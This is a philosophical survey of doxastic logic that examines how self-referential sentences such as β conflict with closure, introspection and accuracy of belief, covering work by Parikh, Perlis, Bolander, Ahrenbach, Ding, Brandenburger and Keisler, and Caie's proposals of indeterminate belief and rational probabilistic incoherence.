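Philosophers had reasons unrelated to β for doubting closure. Parikh begins with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks a slave boy for the side length of a square with an area of eight. The boy knows that a square with sides of two has an area of four. He first guesses that the sides are four, which gives an area of sixteen, and then three, which gives nine. With Socrates's help, he agrees that the right length is the diagonal of the square with sides of two, and Socrates suggests that the boy had the answer in him all along. If so, it is hard to see what the boy learned. Parikh says he came to endorse a sentence he had not endorsed before, and adds that carpenters who make similar deductions build furniture that does not collapse.

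Believing every consequence of their beliefs would also be disastrous for people whose beliefs conflict, because they would believe everything. Such people are common. Parikh cites a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Of the students who tried it, 47 out of 93 at Princeton and 164 out of 293 at the University of Michigan got the price of the ball wrong. The usual wrong answer is ten cents, but the ball costs five.

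In 1991 Stalnaker questioned closure as an idealisation, arguing that an agent that already believed every consequence of its beliefs would have no use for reasoning or computation. A physicist who ignores friction can still explain how a ball rolls, but a theorist who assumes closure leaves out the activity that a theory of reasoning should explain.

These arguments support refusing β less than they seem to. They concern reasoners that have to work for their conclusions, and the step to β takes almost no work. Our agent would also be worse off for making this deduction, unlike the boy, who benefited from his. The arguments do establish that having beliefs does not, by definition, require believing all their consequences.

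Some logicians therefore treat an agent's beliefs and their consequences separately. In *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, Lorini and Romero (2019) call a sentence an explicit belief if it is in the agent's "belief base", which need not contain all its own consequences. They call a sentence an implicit belief if it can be deduced from that base and the common ground. They want robots to be able to represent both what a person actually believes and what she could work out.

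In these terms, β is an implicit belief of our agent but not an explicit one. The original difficulty returns if the agent can also talk about its implicit beliefs. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence equivalent to "This sentence does not follow from what I believe". The set of everything that follows from the agent's beliefs is closed, so the original proof applies to it. If the agent's beliefs are consistent and it has a view on whether this sentence follows from them, that view is false. So an agent that doesn't believe every consequence of its beliefs can know exactly what it believes, but not exactly what follows from those beliefs.

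### A logic of limited belief

Lakemeyer and Levesque's *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that draws some consequences before others. Its logic replaces the single operator B with B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, where BₖX means that the agent believes X at level *k*, and higher levels involve more reasoning.

As in standard doxastic logic, the agent leaves open a set of worlds, but here a world can give a basic sentence a third value, ∗, which counts as support for both the sentence and its negation. At level 0 the agent believes whatever every open world supports. Suppose its only information is that the light is on if Ann is at home, and that the light is on if she is not. One open world gives "Ann is at home" the value ∗ and makes "The light is on" false. It supports the first conditional because it supports "Ann is not at home", and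 the second because it supports "Ann is at home". So at level 0 the agent believes both conditionals without believing that the light is on.

Each new level removes worlds that depend on a ∗ in this way. If the agent's information consists of "or" sentences, this has the same effect as one round of resolution, a rule that combines "A or L" and "not A or L" into "L". The agent therefore believes at level 1 that the light is on. It believes every consequence of its information at some level. If each sentence is short, a computer can work out what the agent believes at any fixed level in time that grows polynomially with the amount of information.

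Positive and negative introspection both hold at every level. At level *k*, the agent has a view on whether it believes each sentence at that level, and this view is correct unless the agent has ruled out every world and so believes everything. It can lack a view on what it believes at higher levels. For example, at level 0 it has no view on whether it believes at level 1 that the light is on, because finding out would take extra work. Lakemeyer and Levesque's 2013 logic let the agent know at level 0 what it would believe at level 8, which they now think is much too strong.

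At level 0, the agent does not believe "Either I believe at level 1 that the light is on, or I do not", even though this is a logical truth. At level 1 it does believe the statement, but the definitions imply that it also wrongly believes that it already believed the statement at level 0.

Lakemeyer and Levesque also tried requiring the agent's beliefs to be consistent and letting the agent use this fact in its reasoning. An agent whose only information is X then believes at level 0 "I do not believe not-Y at level 1" exactly when Y follows from X. Logical omniscience thus returns in the agent's beliefs about what it does not believe. They abandoned the requirement because it would make these beliefs too hard to compute.

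Their language has no names for sentences, so the diagonal lemma does not apply and nobody can use it to construct β. But the language does contain a sentence that behaves like β at level 0. Let ⊥ be a special sentence that no world supports, and let γ be

¬B₀⊥ ∧ (B₁⊥ ∨ ¬B₁⊥).

The second half of γ is a logical truth of a kind that the agent does not believe at level 0 if the agent leaves some world open. In that case, γ is true and the agent does not believe γ at level 0. If the agent leaves no world open, it believes everything, including γ, and γ is false. So γ is true exactly when the agent does not believe it at level 0.

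An agent that leaves some world open correctly believes at level 0 that it does not believe γ at that level. It does not infer γ from this, because at level 0 it does not believe that γ is equivalent to that claim. Our arithmetical agent does believe the corresponding biconditional about β, so it has to refuse to draw the inference.

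## Keeping the sentence out of the language

An agent in a KD45 model believes every consequence of its beliefs, has a view on whether it believes each sentence, and is always right about this. It can meet all three of these conditions, which conflict in the theorem, because its language does not contain β. A philosopher who thinks β comes from a needlessly rich language can therefore keep all three conditions as an ideal and restrict the language instead.

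### Why KD45 agents are safe

An agent is opinionated if, for every sentence X, either BBX or B¬BX holds. It is accurate about its own beliefs if, for every X, BBX implies BX and B¬BX implies ¬BX. An agent with closed beliefs has both properties exactly when it satisfies axioms D, 4 and 5.

Under axioms 4 and 5, the agent always has the true belief about whether it believes X, and under D it doesn't also have the false one. Conversely, an opinionated and accurate agent always has the true belief, so it satisfies 4 and 5. It also satisfies D, because a closed agent with inconsistent beliefs would be wrong about itself.

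A model with a single world, which the agent considers possible, satisfies all of this. The agent believes exactly what is true in that world, so BX always has the same truth value as X. No sentence X is therefore equivalent to ¬BX in this model, so KD45 does not prove such an equivalence for any sentence of its language.

The language can still express equivalences of this form. The superstitious football fan believes W ↔ ¬BW, where W is the sentence "My team will win". A KD45 agent cannot believe this, or X ↔ ¬BX for any other sentence X, because any closed and opinionated agent that did would be wrong about its own beliefs. This restriction is harmless in KD45 as long as the agent has no compelling reason to believe such a biconditional. Arithmetic would give it such a reason if the language contained β.

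### The case for operators

Richard Montague hoped in 1963 to replace modal operators with predicates of sentences. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, uses a telephone number to illustrate one advantage of predicates. Bill and Kathy have the same number, and John believes that Bill's number is 277-1265. Ordinary logic lets us replace a term with another that refers to the same thing, so with an operator we could conclude that John believes that Bill and Kathy share a number, which he may never have realised. Operator logics need special rules to prevent this. If belief is a predicate, the sentence John believes appears only in quotation marks, and ordinary logic doesn't allow terms to be replaced there.

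Montague found, however, that the usual axioms for necessity are inconsistent when necessity is treated as a predicate, though they are consistent when it is treated as an operator. Perlis reports that this result and Thomason's turned researchers away from predicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes modal logics as the most widespread type of epistemic logic.

Operators have advantages besides avoiding contradiction. Perlis mentions Pierre, who knows that *Londres est jolie*, and Peter, who knows that London is pretty. They seem to know the same thing, although they would express it in different sentences. If beliefs are about how the world is, and not about sentences, a theory of belief has no obvious need for code numbers. Someone who takes this view can regard β as an artefact of the coding.

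Another option is to keep the predicate but restrict the axioms. James des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1988 that predicate versions of modal axioms are consistent if we assert them only for sentences that translate sentences of the operator language. β is not such a sentence. The agent built earlier from layers of ordinary truths is right about every sentence in the layers, so it satisfies the restricted axioms. But it is still wrong about β, and we have to change the language to get rid of that error.

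Typed belief predicates keep out any sentence that denies that the agent believes it, as Tarski's hierarchy of languages keeps out the liar sentence. The predicate Bel₀ applies only to sentences that contain no belief predicate, Bel₁ applies only to sentences that contain no belief predicate except Bel₀, and so on. The diagonal lemma still yields a sentence β₀ equivalent to ¬Bel₀(⌜β₀⌝). But β₀ contains Bel₀, so Bel₀ does not apply to it, and β₀ is trivially true. The agent can believe β₀ and correctly report this belief using Bel₁. If an agent believes every truth of the typed language, its beliefs are closed under consequence, and it is right about whether it believes each sentence, using a predicate of a high enough level.

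Perlis suggests that it is natural to think of such levels as stages in time. When people examine their own minds, they look back at an earlier state, so a belief formed at one o'clock may be about everything they believed at noon. His own example is an agent with only two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has only two, it then has three, though it is right about how many it had before.

Ordinary beliefs do not fit neatly into levels. Suppose Ann believes that something Bob believes is false, and Bob believes that something Ann believes is false. For each belief to cover the other, each would need a higher level than the other. This is impossible, so at least one of them must mean less than it seems to. Saul Kripke made a similar objection to Tarski's hierarchy in 1975. The typed language also cannot express "I have no false beliefs at any level".

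### What operators cannot express

In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, Bolander (2003) prefers predicates to operators because operators cannot express general claims about what someone knows or believes. In one example, a software agent called Ole sends two others, Bill and Sue, to search the Internet for information about cool jazz. Their reports show that Bill has been everywhere Sue has been. Ole infers that Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz, so he questions only Bill and gives Sue another task.

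With predicates, Ole can write "Bill knows everything Sue knows" as ∀x(K_Sue(x) → K_Bill(x)), where ∀x means "for every x". An operator must be followed by a sentence, so the variable x cannot come after it. For the same reason, the basic operator language cannot express "John believes that he has a false belief". Bolander accepts that one could add a special operator for "knows more than", but he thinks an agent should not need a new logic whenever it wants to say something new about knowledge.

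Perlis argues that operators seemed safer than Montague's predicates only because their language, unlike Montague's, could not describe its own sentences or the results of altering them. To compare the two fairly, he gives both abilities to a language with operators. He starts with S5, the most common logic of knowledge, in which agents know all the theorems of the logic, whatever they know is true, and they know when they do not know something. He then adds a truth predicate and a way to name the result of substituting one expression into another.

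An unrestricted truth predicate would cause a contradiction by itself, because of the liar sentence, so Perlis uses a restricted one, based on work by Paul Gilmore and by Kripke, which is consistent on its own. It makes "X is true" equivalent to X unless X contains the phrase "is not true". By substitution he obtains a sentence R equivalent to "I do not know that R is true". In R the "not" applies to "know", so the restriction does not apply, and R is equivalent to "I do not know R".

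R then leads to a contradiction, as in the paradox of the knower. The agent cannot know R, because R would then be false. This proves R, and since the agent knows every theorem, it knows R after all.

Because the argument uses neither kind of introspection, it refutes any logic in this richer language whose agents know all its theorems and know only truths. If we replace "know" with "believe", the same construction gives a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe R", and KD45 becomes inconsistent as well. Caie's Burge-Buridan sentence likewise needs a truth predicate and a name. So operators keep β out only if the language also lacks a truth predicate or the means to refer to its own sentences.

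In Perlis's second theorem, substitution is itself an operator and the language needs no names. This theorem tells us less about belief. Its proof produces a sentence equivalent to its own negation without mentioning belief or knowledge, so the contradiction comes from the substitution operator.

A defender of KD45 could respond by excluding truth predicates and names as well. Perlis thinks this would make the language unsuitable for ordinary reasoning. He imagines asking a system why it said "Mr. Smith" and not "John". Without a concept of its own words, the system could not understand the question. In his own solution, he goes back to predicates, interprets belief as provability and knowledge as true belief, and keeps positive introspection but gives up negative introspection. Like the agent that believes the theorems of arithmetic, his agent therefore has no view on whether it believes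 β.

### Logics meant to survive self-reference

Seth Ahrenbach argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that we should change the logic and let agents consider self-referential sentences. He uses Löb's theorem to argue against KD45, and shows that it also rules out S5 and S4 (Hintikka's preferred logic of knowledge). Both have positive introspection (in S5 it follows from the other axioms), so Löb's theorem holds for them once the language has the necessary sentences. Their agents also know "if I know X, then X" for every X, so by Löb's theorem they know every X, including contradictions. Since whatever they know is true, the logics are inconsistent.

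Ahrenbach expects some logicians to reply that their languages contain no self-referential sentences. He answers that these logicians often add common knowledge to their logics, and that common knowledge is self-referential, because X is common knowledge exactly when X is true and everybody knows that X is common knowledge. This answer is not convincing, because a language can allow this harmless kind of self-reference without allowing the kind behind Löb's theorem. S5 with common knowledge is consistent because the self-referential part of the definition is not negated. In the sentences behind Löb's theorem, such as "if I believe this sentence, then X", the self-referential part is in the "if" part of a conditional, which works like a negation.

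He proposes two new logics. In both, agents' knowledge and beliefs are closed, and agents know the theorems of the logic. The other axioms are below, where KX means "the agent knows X".

| Axiom | Formula | Which logics have it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows is true | KX → X | Both |
| What the agent knows, it believes | KX → BX | Both |
| The agent's beliefs are consistent | BX → ¬B¬X | Both |
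| Reasonable belief: if the agent believes X, it does not believe that it does not know X | BX → ¬B¬KX | The "reasonable" logic |
| Supported belief: if the agent believes X, it does not know that it does not know X | BX → ¬K¬KX | The "supported" logic |

These logics give up positive and negative introspection for both knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach drops positive introspection because Löb's theorem depends on it. He drops negative introspection for belief because, together with reasonable belief, it would imply positive introspection. He also considers requiring an agent that believes X to believe that it *knows* X, but he finds this overconfident, and it too would imply positive introspection.

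Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem does not follow from his axioms. But the logics are still inconsistent with β. Suppose an agent believes that it does not believe X. It knows that it believes whatever it knows, so it infers that it does not know X. The axiom of reasonable belief then implies that it does not believe X. The logics therefore contain the principle of accuracy about non-belief. Cook's argument shows that no consistent logic with β can contain this principle if its agents believe its theorems.

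The supported logic has the same problem, because supported belief implies reasonable belief. Suppose an agent believes X and believes that it does not know X. By closure, it believes "X, but I do not know X". Nobody can know this sentence, since knowing the first half would make the second half false. The agent knows this theorem, so it knows that it does not know the sentence. By the axiom of supported belief, it therefore does not believe the sentence, which contradicts the supposition. The two logics are therefore equivalent, although Ahrenbach describes the supported one as weaker.

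Perlis's argument about R also applies to both logics, because their agents know only truths and know every theorem. If we remove knowledge altogether, we are left with closure and consistency for belief. Caie's two-world model shows that these are compatible with β, but the agent in that model is wrong about what it believes. So Ahrenbach's attempt to keep the sentence and repair the logic leads back to an agent that lacks accuracy.

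### A proposition on a board

A logician who wants Bolander's general claims but not names for sentences can add quantifiers over propositions. "Bill knows everything Sue knows" then becomes ∀p(K_Sue p → K_Bill p), where p stands for a proposition and not for the code of a sentence. Ding (2021), in *Propositional Quantification and Comparison in Modal Logic*, gives an example of what this adds. One woman leaves open only the actual world. Another leaves open two worlds, which agree on every basic sentence of the language. The same sentences of the basic operator language are true of both women. But there is a truth that only the second woman does not know, because she cannot tell which of her two worlds is actual. With quantifiers, we can express her ignorance as ∃p(p ∧ ¬Kp), where ∃p means "for some p".

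This language still has no codes or truth predicate. To bring the problem back, we need only add an operator O for "it is on the board that". Let *p* be the proposition

∀q(Oq → ¬Bq),

which says that the agent believes nothing on the board. A KD45 agent cannot believe that *p*, and only *p*, is on the board. Suppose that it did. It could then reason in two steps:

1. If *p* is true, I believe nothing on the board. Since *p* is on the board, I do not believe *p*.
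2. If I do not believe *p*, then I believe nothing on the board, because nothing else is on it. So *p* is true.

By closure the agent would believe *p* ↔ ¬B*p*, and no KD45 agent believes a biconditional of this form.

The logic remains consistent because *p* can be the only proposition on the board as long as the agent is mistaken or undecided about this. For example, suppose the agent wrongly thinks the board is empty. It then believes *p*, because an empty board contains nothing it believes. But *p* is false, because it is on the board and the agent believes it. An agent standing in front of the board could easily read it, yet in this logic the agent cannot believe what it reads. Closure, opinionation and accuracy are therefore compatible in this language only if the agent does not know a simple fact about its surroundings.

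Arthur Prior proved a related theorem in 1961 that assumes nothing about belief or introspection. Williamson, in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano*, points out that it holds for any operator Q that applies to sentences:

Q∀p(Qp → ¬p) → (∃p(Qp ∧ p) ∧ ∃p(Qp ∧ ¬p)).

Let Qp mean "Ann writes that p", and suppose that Ann writes that everything she writes is false. If this were true, it would be false, because she writes it. So it is false, and Ann writes at least one falsehood. Since not everything she writes is false, she also writes at least one truth, which must be something else. It is hard to see how this could follow from logic, since she could apparently write one sentence and stop.

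Andrew Bacon and Gabriel Uzquiano have generalised Prior's argument and Dmitry Mirimanoff's argument about sets to derive further limits on what people can think. The theorem about the board belongs with these results, but it needs the introspection axioms because it restricts what the agent can believe is on the board, whereas Prior's theorem restricts what can be on the board.

### Ways to block the argument

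Williamson acknowledges that he cannot ignore Prior's theorem, because it can be derived in the kind of logic he defends. He was responding to Bacon, John Hawthorne and Uzquiano, who explore ways to avoid such results. One way is to restrict the rule that whatever holds of all propositions holds of each proposition we can express. The agent's first step would then fail, because it could not infer "if *p* is on the board, I do not believe *p*" from "I believe nothing on the board". But "I believe nothing on the board" might then be true even if I believe *p* and *p* is on the board.

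Bertrand Russell's older solution sorts propositions into orders. A proposition about all propositions of one order belongs to the next order up, so *p* is not among the propositions it quantifies over. This works like the typed belief predicates and has the same drawback when Ann and Bob have beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Bacon has since suggested that the fault lies in how belief interacts with quantifiers. He holds that belief contexts are opaque, as in the example of John and the telephone number, so we cannot always replace one expression with another after "John believes that", even when both stand for the same thing. He adds that we cannot always infer from "I think that I am not thinking a truth" that there is a particular proposition I am thinking. He still accepts that there is a proposition that I am not thinking a truth, which those who restrict quantifiers to avoid paradoxical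 propositions have to deny.

On this view, both steps of the agent's reasoning about the board fail. In the first, the agent substitutes *p* for the variable q after the belief operator. In the second, the agent assumes that if *p* is the only proposition on the board, and the agent does not believe *p*, then the agent does not believe whatever is on the board. The agent can therefore know what is on the board without coming to believe *p* ↔ ¬B*p*.

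But opacity also blocks inferences that we wanted from the quantifiers. If Bill knows everything Sue knows, and Sue knows that a certain record came out in 1959, we could no longer conclude that Bill knows it too. Ole relied on this inference when he decided to question only Bill. Opacity also doesn't help with β in a language that has the predicate Bel, because the proof about β never replaces one name with another or uses a quantifier over beliefs. So Bacon's solution can support a restriction on language but cannot replace one.

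### Modest agents

Ding studies KD45 with propositional quantifiers. In the usual models, the quantifiers range over every set of possible worlds, and each agent believes that everything it believes is true: B∀p(Bp → p). This holds because, in any world that a KD45 agent leaves open, the agent also leaves that same world open, so whatever it believes there is true there. Ding calls the principle immodest and argues that a logic of ideal belief should not include it. Closure, consistency and introspection do not seem to require an agent to trust all its beliefs together.

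He gives the example of an agent that believes whatever has probability 1. Somebody picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random. Each number has probability zero of being picked, so the agent believes that it was not picked. But the agent also knows that some number was picked. It therefore believes that one of its beliefs is false, although it cannot say which.

KD45 agents believe "if I believe X, then X" for each X taken separately. Ding replaces sets of worlds with a more abstract algebra of propositions so that an agent can believe every such instance without believing the generalisation. In this algebra, the agent believes all the ordinary logical consequences of its beliefs, but it can believe infinitely many propositions without believing their conjunction. The agent with the random number is an example.

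Ding finds that these models satisfy a stronger form of positive introspection: if the agent believes every instance of a claim, it believes that it believes every instance. This does not follow from KD45 and the standard rules for quantifiers. Adding it as an axiom gives a logic whose theorems are exactly the formulas that hold in all his models, and a program can decide which formulas are theorems. Dekker's *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers* (2024) discusses another such logic, for agents that satisfy the modesty principle B∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p), "I believe that one of my beliefs is false". Christopher Steinsvold had proposed two kinds of model for these agents, and Dekker proves that a single set of axioms fits both.

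These results show that an agent can be accurate about what it believes and still believe, like Bolander's John, that it has a false belief. This requires neither code numbers nor a predicate of sentences. But Ding's logic keeps the ordinary rule for quantifiers, so once we add the operator O, the argument about the board works in his models too. Besides excluding names for sentences, we must therefore either exclude operators like O from the language or ensure that the agent never has certain beliefs about what they apply to.

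### Ann, Bob and the missing belief

Game theorists meet a similar problem when they describe what players believe about each other. A player choosing a strategy may have to consider what her opponent believes about her, so her reasoning can be partly about herself. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, express the problem in one sentence: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

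They call a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all her others, her assumption. They represent each player, Ann and Bob, by a set of states, and each state leaves open some of the other player's states. In a given state, a player believes a statement about the other if it is true in every state left open, and assumes it if it is true in all of those states and in no others. A model is complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language about one player is true in some state, the other player assumes it in some state.

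Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". Let D be the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". D is true in a state of Ann's when every state she leaves open for Bob rules out that state. Suppose a model is complete and D is true in some state. Then Bob assumes D in some state of his. "Bob assumes D" is also a statement of the language, so Ann assumes it in some state of hers, *a*.

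Every state that *a* leaves open for Bob assumes D, so each leaves *a* open exactly when D is true in *a*. If D is true in *a*, they all leave *a* open, but D requires that none do. If D is false in *a*, none of them leaves *a* open, which makes D true. Both cases are contradictory, so the model cannot be complete. The rest of the proof uses simpler statements, such as "Bob rules out nothing", to show that a complete model would have a state in which D is true.

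Every model therefore has what Brandenburger and Keisler call a hole, a statement that is true of one player in some state but that the other player never assumes. The result doesn't require either player to have views about her own beliefs, because the self-reference runs from Ann to Bob and back. It does depend on the strong notion of assumption, since they show that complete models can exist if players need only believe the relevant statements. The argument about the board likewise needed the agent to believe that *only* one proposition was there.

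Brandenburger and Keisler infer that game theorists face a basic limitation. The theorist describes the players in first-order logic, and it would be odd to deny the players the same language. But players who have it can think about some statements that they cannot assume. This matters because some explanations of how players reason require complete models. Two of these explanations support backward induction, the method of solving a game by working back from the last move to the first. The theorists who proposed them avoid the contradiction by, in effect, limiting what the players can express.

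Such a limit need not be severe. Brandenburger and Keisler construct complete models for a language that has "and", "or", quantifiers, belief and assumption, but no negation, so players in these models cannot state that an assumption is wrong. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether some logic can express rationality and belief in the other player's rationality, have complete models for every game, and still yield the standard solutions.

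## Indeterminate belief and degrees of belief

The proof that closure, opinionation and accuracy conflict assumes that the agent either believes β or does not. Michael Caie rejects this assumption and holds that it can be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes β. Other theorists replace belief with probabilities, so that an agent can be halfway between accepting a sentence and rejecting it.

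### Caie's indeterminate belief

Caie defended his view in "Belief and Indeterminacy" (2012), which he wrote as part of his dissertation, according to Syracuse University's *Caie Article Published* (2013). In the dissertation, he compares β with the sentence "This sentence is not necessarily true". On the usual logic of necessity, that sentence leads to a contradiction by almost the same steps as β does for a consistent and closed agent with both kinds of introspection. If such an agent believes β, then it does not believe β, and if it does not, then it does, so both cases lead to a contradiction.

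Some logicians avoid the liar paradox by weakening classical logic. Caie shows that each of the main ways of doing this also blocks the argument about β.

| Type of logic | Classical rule it gives up | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paracomplete | Excluded middle: "X or not X" always holds | It is indeterminate whether the agent believes β, and we cannot assert that it either does or does not |
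| Supervaluationist | Proof by cases: whatever follows from X and also from Y follows from "X or Y" | The agent either believes β or does not, but it is indeterminate which |
| Paraconsistent | Explosion: a contradiction entails everything | The agent both believes β and does not |

The 2012 article takes the paracomplete approach. In the simplest models, every sentence has the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½ (indeterminate). The value of "not X" is 1 minus the value of X, and the value of "the agent believes X" is the lowest value X takes in any world the agent leaves open. Suppose there is only one world, and the agent leaves it open. Then "the agent believes β" has the same value as β. But β is equivalent to "the agent does not believe β", so its value *v* satisfies *v* = 1 − *v*, which makes *v* equal to ½. In classical logic, β cannot have a value in this one-world model, because neither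 0 nor 1 solves the equation.

Caie proves that an agent in such a model can believe the biconditional about β, have consistent beliefs, believe everything that follows from them, and satisfy both introspection conditions. This requires a special "if and only if", which is true whenever both sides have the same value. The ordinary one, built from "and", "or" and "not", would have the value ½ here.

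A paracomplete logician refuses to assert "the agent believes β or it does not", but does not assert the negation of this sentence either. Asserting the negation would mean describing the agent as neither believing β nor failing to believe it. It would then follow that the agent does not believe β and also that it is not the case that it does not believe β, which is a contradiction.

The introspection conditions still hold, but opinionation does not fully hold. In the one-world model, "the agent believes that it believes β" and "the agent believes that it does not believe β" both have the value ½, and so does their disjunction. It is therefore indeterminate whether the agent has a view on β. Closure also requires less. A classically closed agent believes "I believe β or I do not" because this is a logical truth. In the weaker logic it is not a logical truth, and it is indeterminate whether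 the agent believes it.

The supervaluationist version keeps more, including the claim that the agent is opinionated. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of settling what is indeterminate, and on each way of settling whether the agent believes β, the agent has the matching belief about itself. Proof by cases fails because the two halves of the argument show only that neither "the agent believes β" nor "the agent does not believe β" is true on *every* way of settling the matter. The sentence "the agent believes β or the agent does not believe β" can still be true on all of them.

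### What the weaker logic costs

Caie's case for indeterminate belief depends on whether classical logic is correct everywhere. If it is, we have to give up one of the conditions on belief. But if the liar paradox already gives us reason to abandon it for some sentences, Caie thinks we should abandon it for β as well. He argues that, other things being equal, we should prefer the description of an agent's mind that makes the agent most rational.

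In his later survey of doxastic logic, Caie acknowledges that weakening the logic would be ad hoc without independent motivation, and that it is controversial whether there is any. The liar provides less motivation than one might hope. In classical logic, the liar sentence and the usual principles about truth lead to a contradiction, whereas Caie's two-world model shows that the biconditional about β is classically consistent. The biconditional leads to a contradiction only when we add conditions on the agent, and a classical logician can reply that the agent fails one of them.

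Whether belief can be indeterminate in this way may also depend on what beliefs are. On the view Caie calls atomist, each belief is a separate physical or functional state of the brain, or of whatever else realises the agent's mind, and an agent believes β exactly when it is in the corresponding state. Plausibly, an agent is always either definitely in that state or definitely not in it, and if so, there is also a definite answer to whether it believes β. An atomist could reply that such states have vague boundaries, but would then need a non-classical theory of vagueness too.

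The alternative view, which Caie calls holist and finds in Stalnaker and Lewis, is that a state of belief just divides the possible worlds into those the agent leaves open and those it rules out. This division can be sharp even if it is indeterminate whether β is true in the open worlds. It is then indeterminate whether the agent believes β, although nothing in its head is indeterminate. So a defender of indeterminate belief does best to adopt the holist view.

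Caie concludes that when a sentence is indeterminate, it should also be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes it. Requiring the agent not to believe such a sentence would bring the problem back, because a closed agent with negative introspection cannot simply fail to believe β. The conclusion applies even to the liar sentence, which most non-classical logicians would not have expected to be relevant to the mind.

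Brouwer doubts that people could come to have indeterminate attitudes by reflection. In *A Paradox of Rejection*, he considers the suggestion that thinking about such a sentence leaves a person confused, and that to be confused is to have indeterminate attitudes. He sees no good way to settle what confusion is. But before people think about the sentence, they have no attitude to it, and nothing they discover seems to move them from there to an indeterminate attitude. Brouwer accepts that this matters less for ideal agents, who might be capable of mental feats that we are not.

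Brouwer's main objection is that a new sentence brings the paradox back. His original proposition R was "I reject R", and Caie's approach would make it indeterminate whether the agent rejects it. Brouwer replaces it with R\*, "I determinately reject R\*". Suppose the agent's attitudes to R\* are indeterminate. Then it does not determinately reject R\*, and if it knows its own mind, it should determinately reject the claim that it does. That claim is R\*, so the agent determinately rejects R\*. By introspection it also accepts that it determinately rejects R\*, which means it accepts R\*. It therefore both accepts and rejects R\*.

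A defender of Caie could say that it is indeterminate whether the agent's attitudes to R\* are indeterminate. Brouwer replies that this would show at most that it is indeterminate whether the agent faces the problem. The defender would also need further levels of indeterminacy for further sentences, without end. This may not be a serious objection, since nobody objects to infinitely many degrees of belief. But the first level was supposed to solve the problem, and it does so only for agents that cannot express "determinately".

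### A sentence about a probability

Let P(X) be the agent's probability for the sentence X, meaning its confidence in X on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Coherence plays the role of closure, because if X entails Y, a coherent agent is at least as confident of Y as of X, and it gives the same probability to sentences it is certain are equivalent. The probabilities of X and "not X" add up to 1.

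If the agent's language can express P, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to the claim that the agent's probability for λ is below one half:

λ ↔ P(⌜λ⌝) < ½.

Now suppose that the agent is also certain of its exact probabilities. If P(X) is 0.3, it gives probability 1 to "my probability for X is 0.3". This takes the place of opinionation and accuracy together. No coherent agent can have this kind of certainty about λ:

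- If P(λ) is 0.3, the agent is certain that P(λ) is below one half. This is equivalent to λ, so P(λ) is 1.
- If P(λ) is 0.7, the agent is certain that P(λ) is not below one half, so P(λ) is 0.
- If P(λ) is exactly ½, the agent is certain of that, and one half is not below one half, so P(λ) is again 0.

Every other number gives the same result, because any value below one half would have to equal 1, and any value of one half or more would have to equal 0.

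Caie's dissertation contains this argument with 0.9 in place of one half. He points out that it does not require the full laws of probability, only that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1. The result therefore also covers theorists who measure confidence with Dempster-Shafer functions, which allow the two to add up to less than 1.

Moving from belief to probability does not by itself remove the conflict. A coherent agent can still be certain of an exact value for P(λ), but it will be wrong. For example, if it is certain that P(λ) is 0.7, then P(λ) is actually 0.

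### Giving up coherence

The obvious alternative, keeping exact self-knowledge and letting the agent be incoherent, is irrational according to well-known arguments. In one, the agent treats its probability for X as a fair price in dollars for a bet that pays $1 if X is true. If its probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets, each of which it considers fair, that together lose money whatever happens. Another argument concerns how far the agent's probabilities are from the truth. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible world. In his dissertation, Caie treated these arguments as a serious obstacle to giving up coherence.

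"Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) argues that coherence is not always the best way to be accurate. A small calculation with λ shows why. We measure inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the results.

| P(λ) | P(not λ) | Is λ true? | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
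| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

The first row is incoherent because its two probabilities add up to 1.5, but no other pair is as accurate. If P(λ) is below one half, λ is true and the agent's probability for it is off by more than one half. If P(λ) is one half or more, λ is false and the agent's probability for it is off by at least one half.

The usual accuracy argument compares probabilities while keeping the world fixed, but here the agent's choice of probabilities changes which world it is in. According to the argument, the agent in the first row should move to the coherent pair in the third, because the move would reduce its inaccuracy from 0.25 to 0.125 if λ stayed false, and from 1.25 to 1.125 if λ were true. But the agent makes λ true by lowering its probability for λ, so its inaccuracy rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

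Betting does not favour coherence here either, because every agent that trades at its own probabilities loses money on λ, coherent or not. If P(λ) is below one half, a bookmaker who knows this can buy a bet on λ from the agent at that price and be sure to collect $1. If P(λ) is one half or more, the bookmaker can sell the agent a bet on λ that is sure to pay nothing.

Catrin Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 that his standard of accuracy has other consequences that are hard to accept. It can require an agent to be mistaken about its own probabilities, and to be less than certain of simple logical truths. The second can happen with a sentence μ equivalent to "my probability for μ is below one half, and my probability for '0 = 0' is above 0.9". If the agent is certain that 0 = 0, then μ, like λ, is true exactly when the agent's probability for it is below one half, and the agent's inaccuracy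 is at least 0.25. But if the agent lowers its probability for "0 = 0" to 0.9, μ is false whatever else it thinks, so it can give μ probability 0. Its total inaccuracy is then 0.1 squared, or 0.01, so the standard requires it to be less than certain that 0 = 0.

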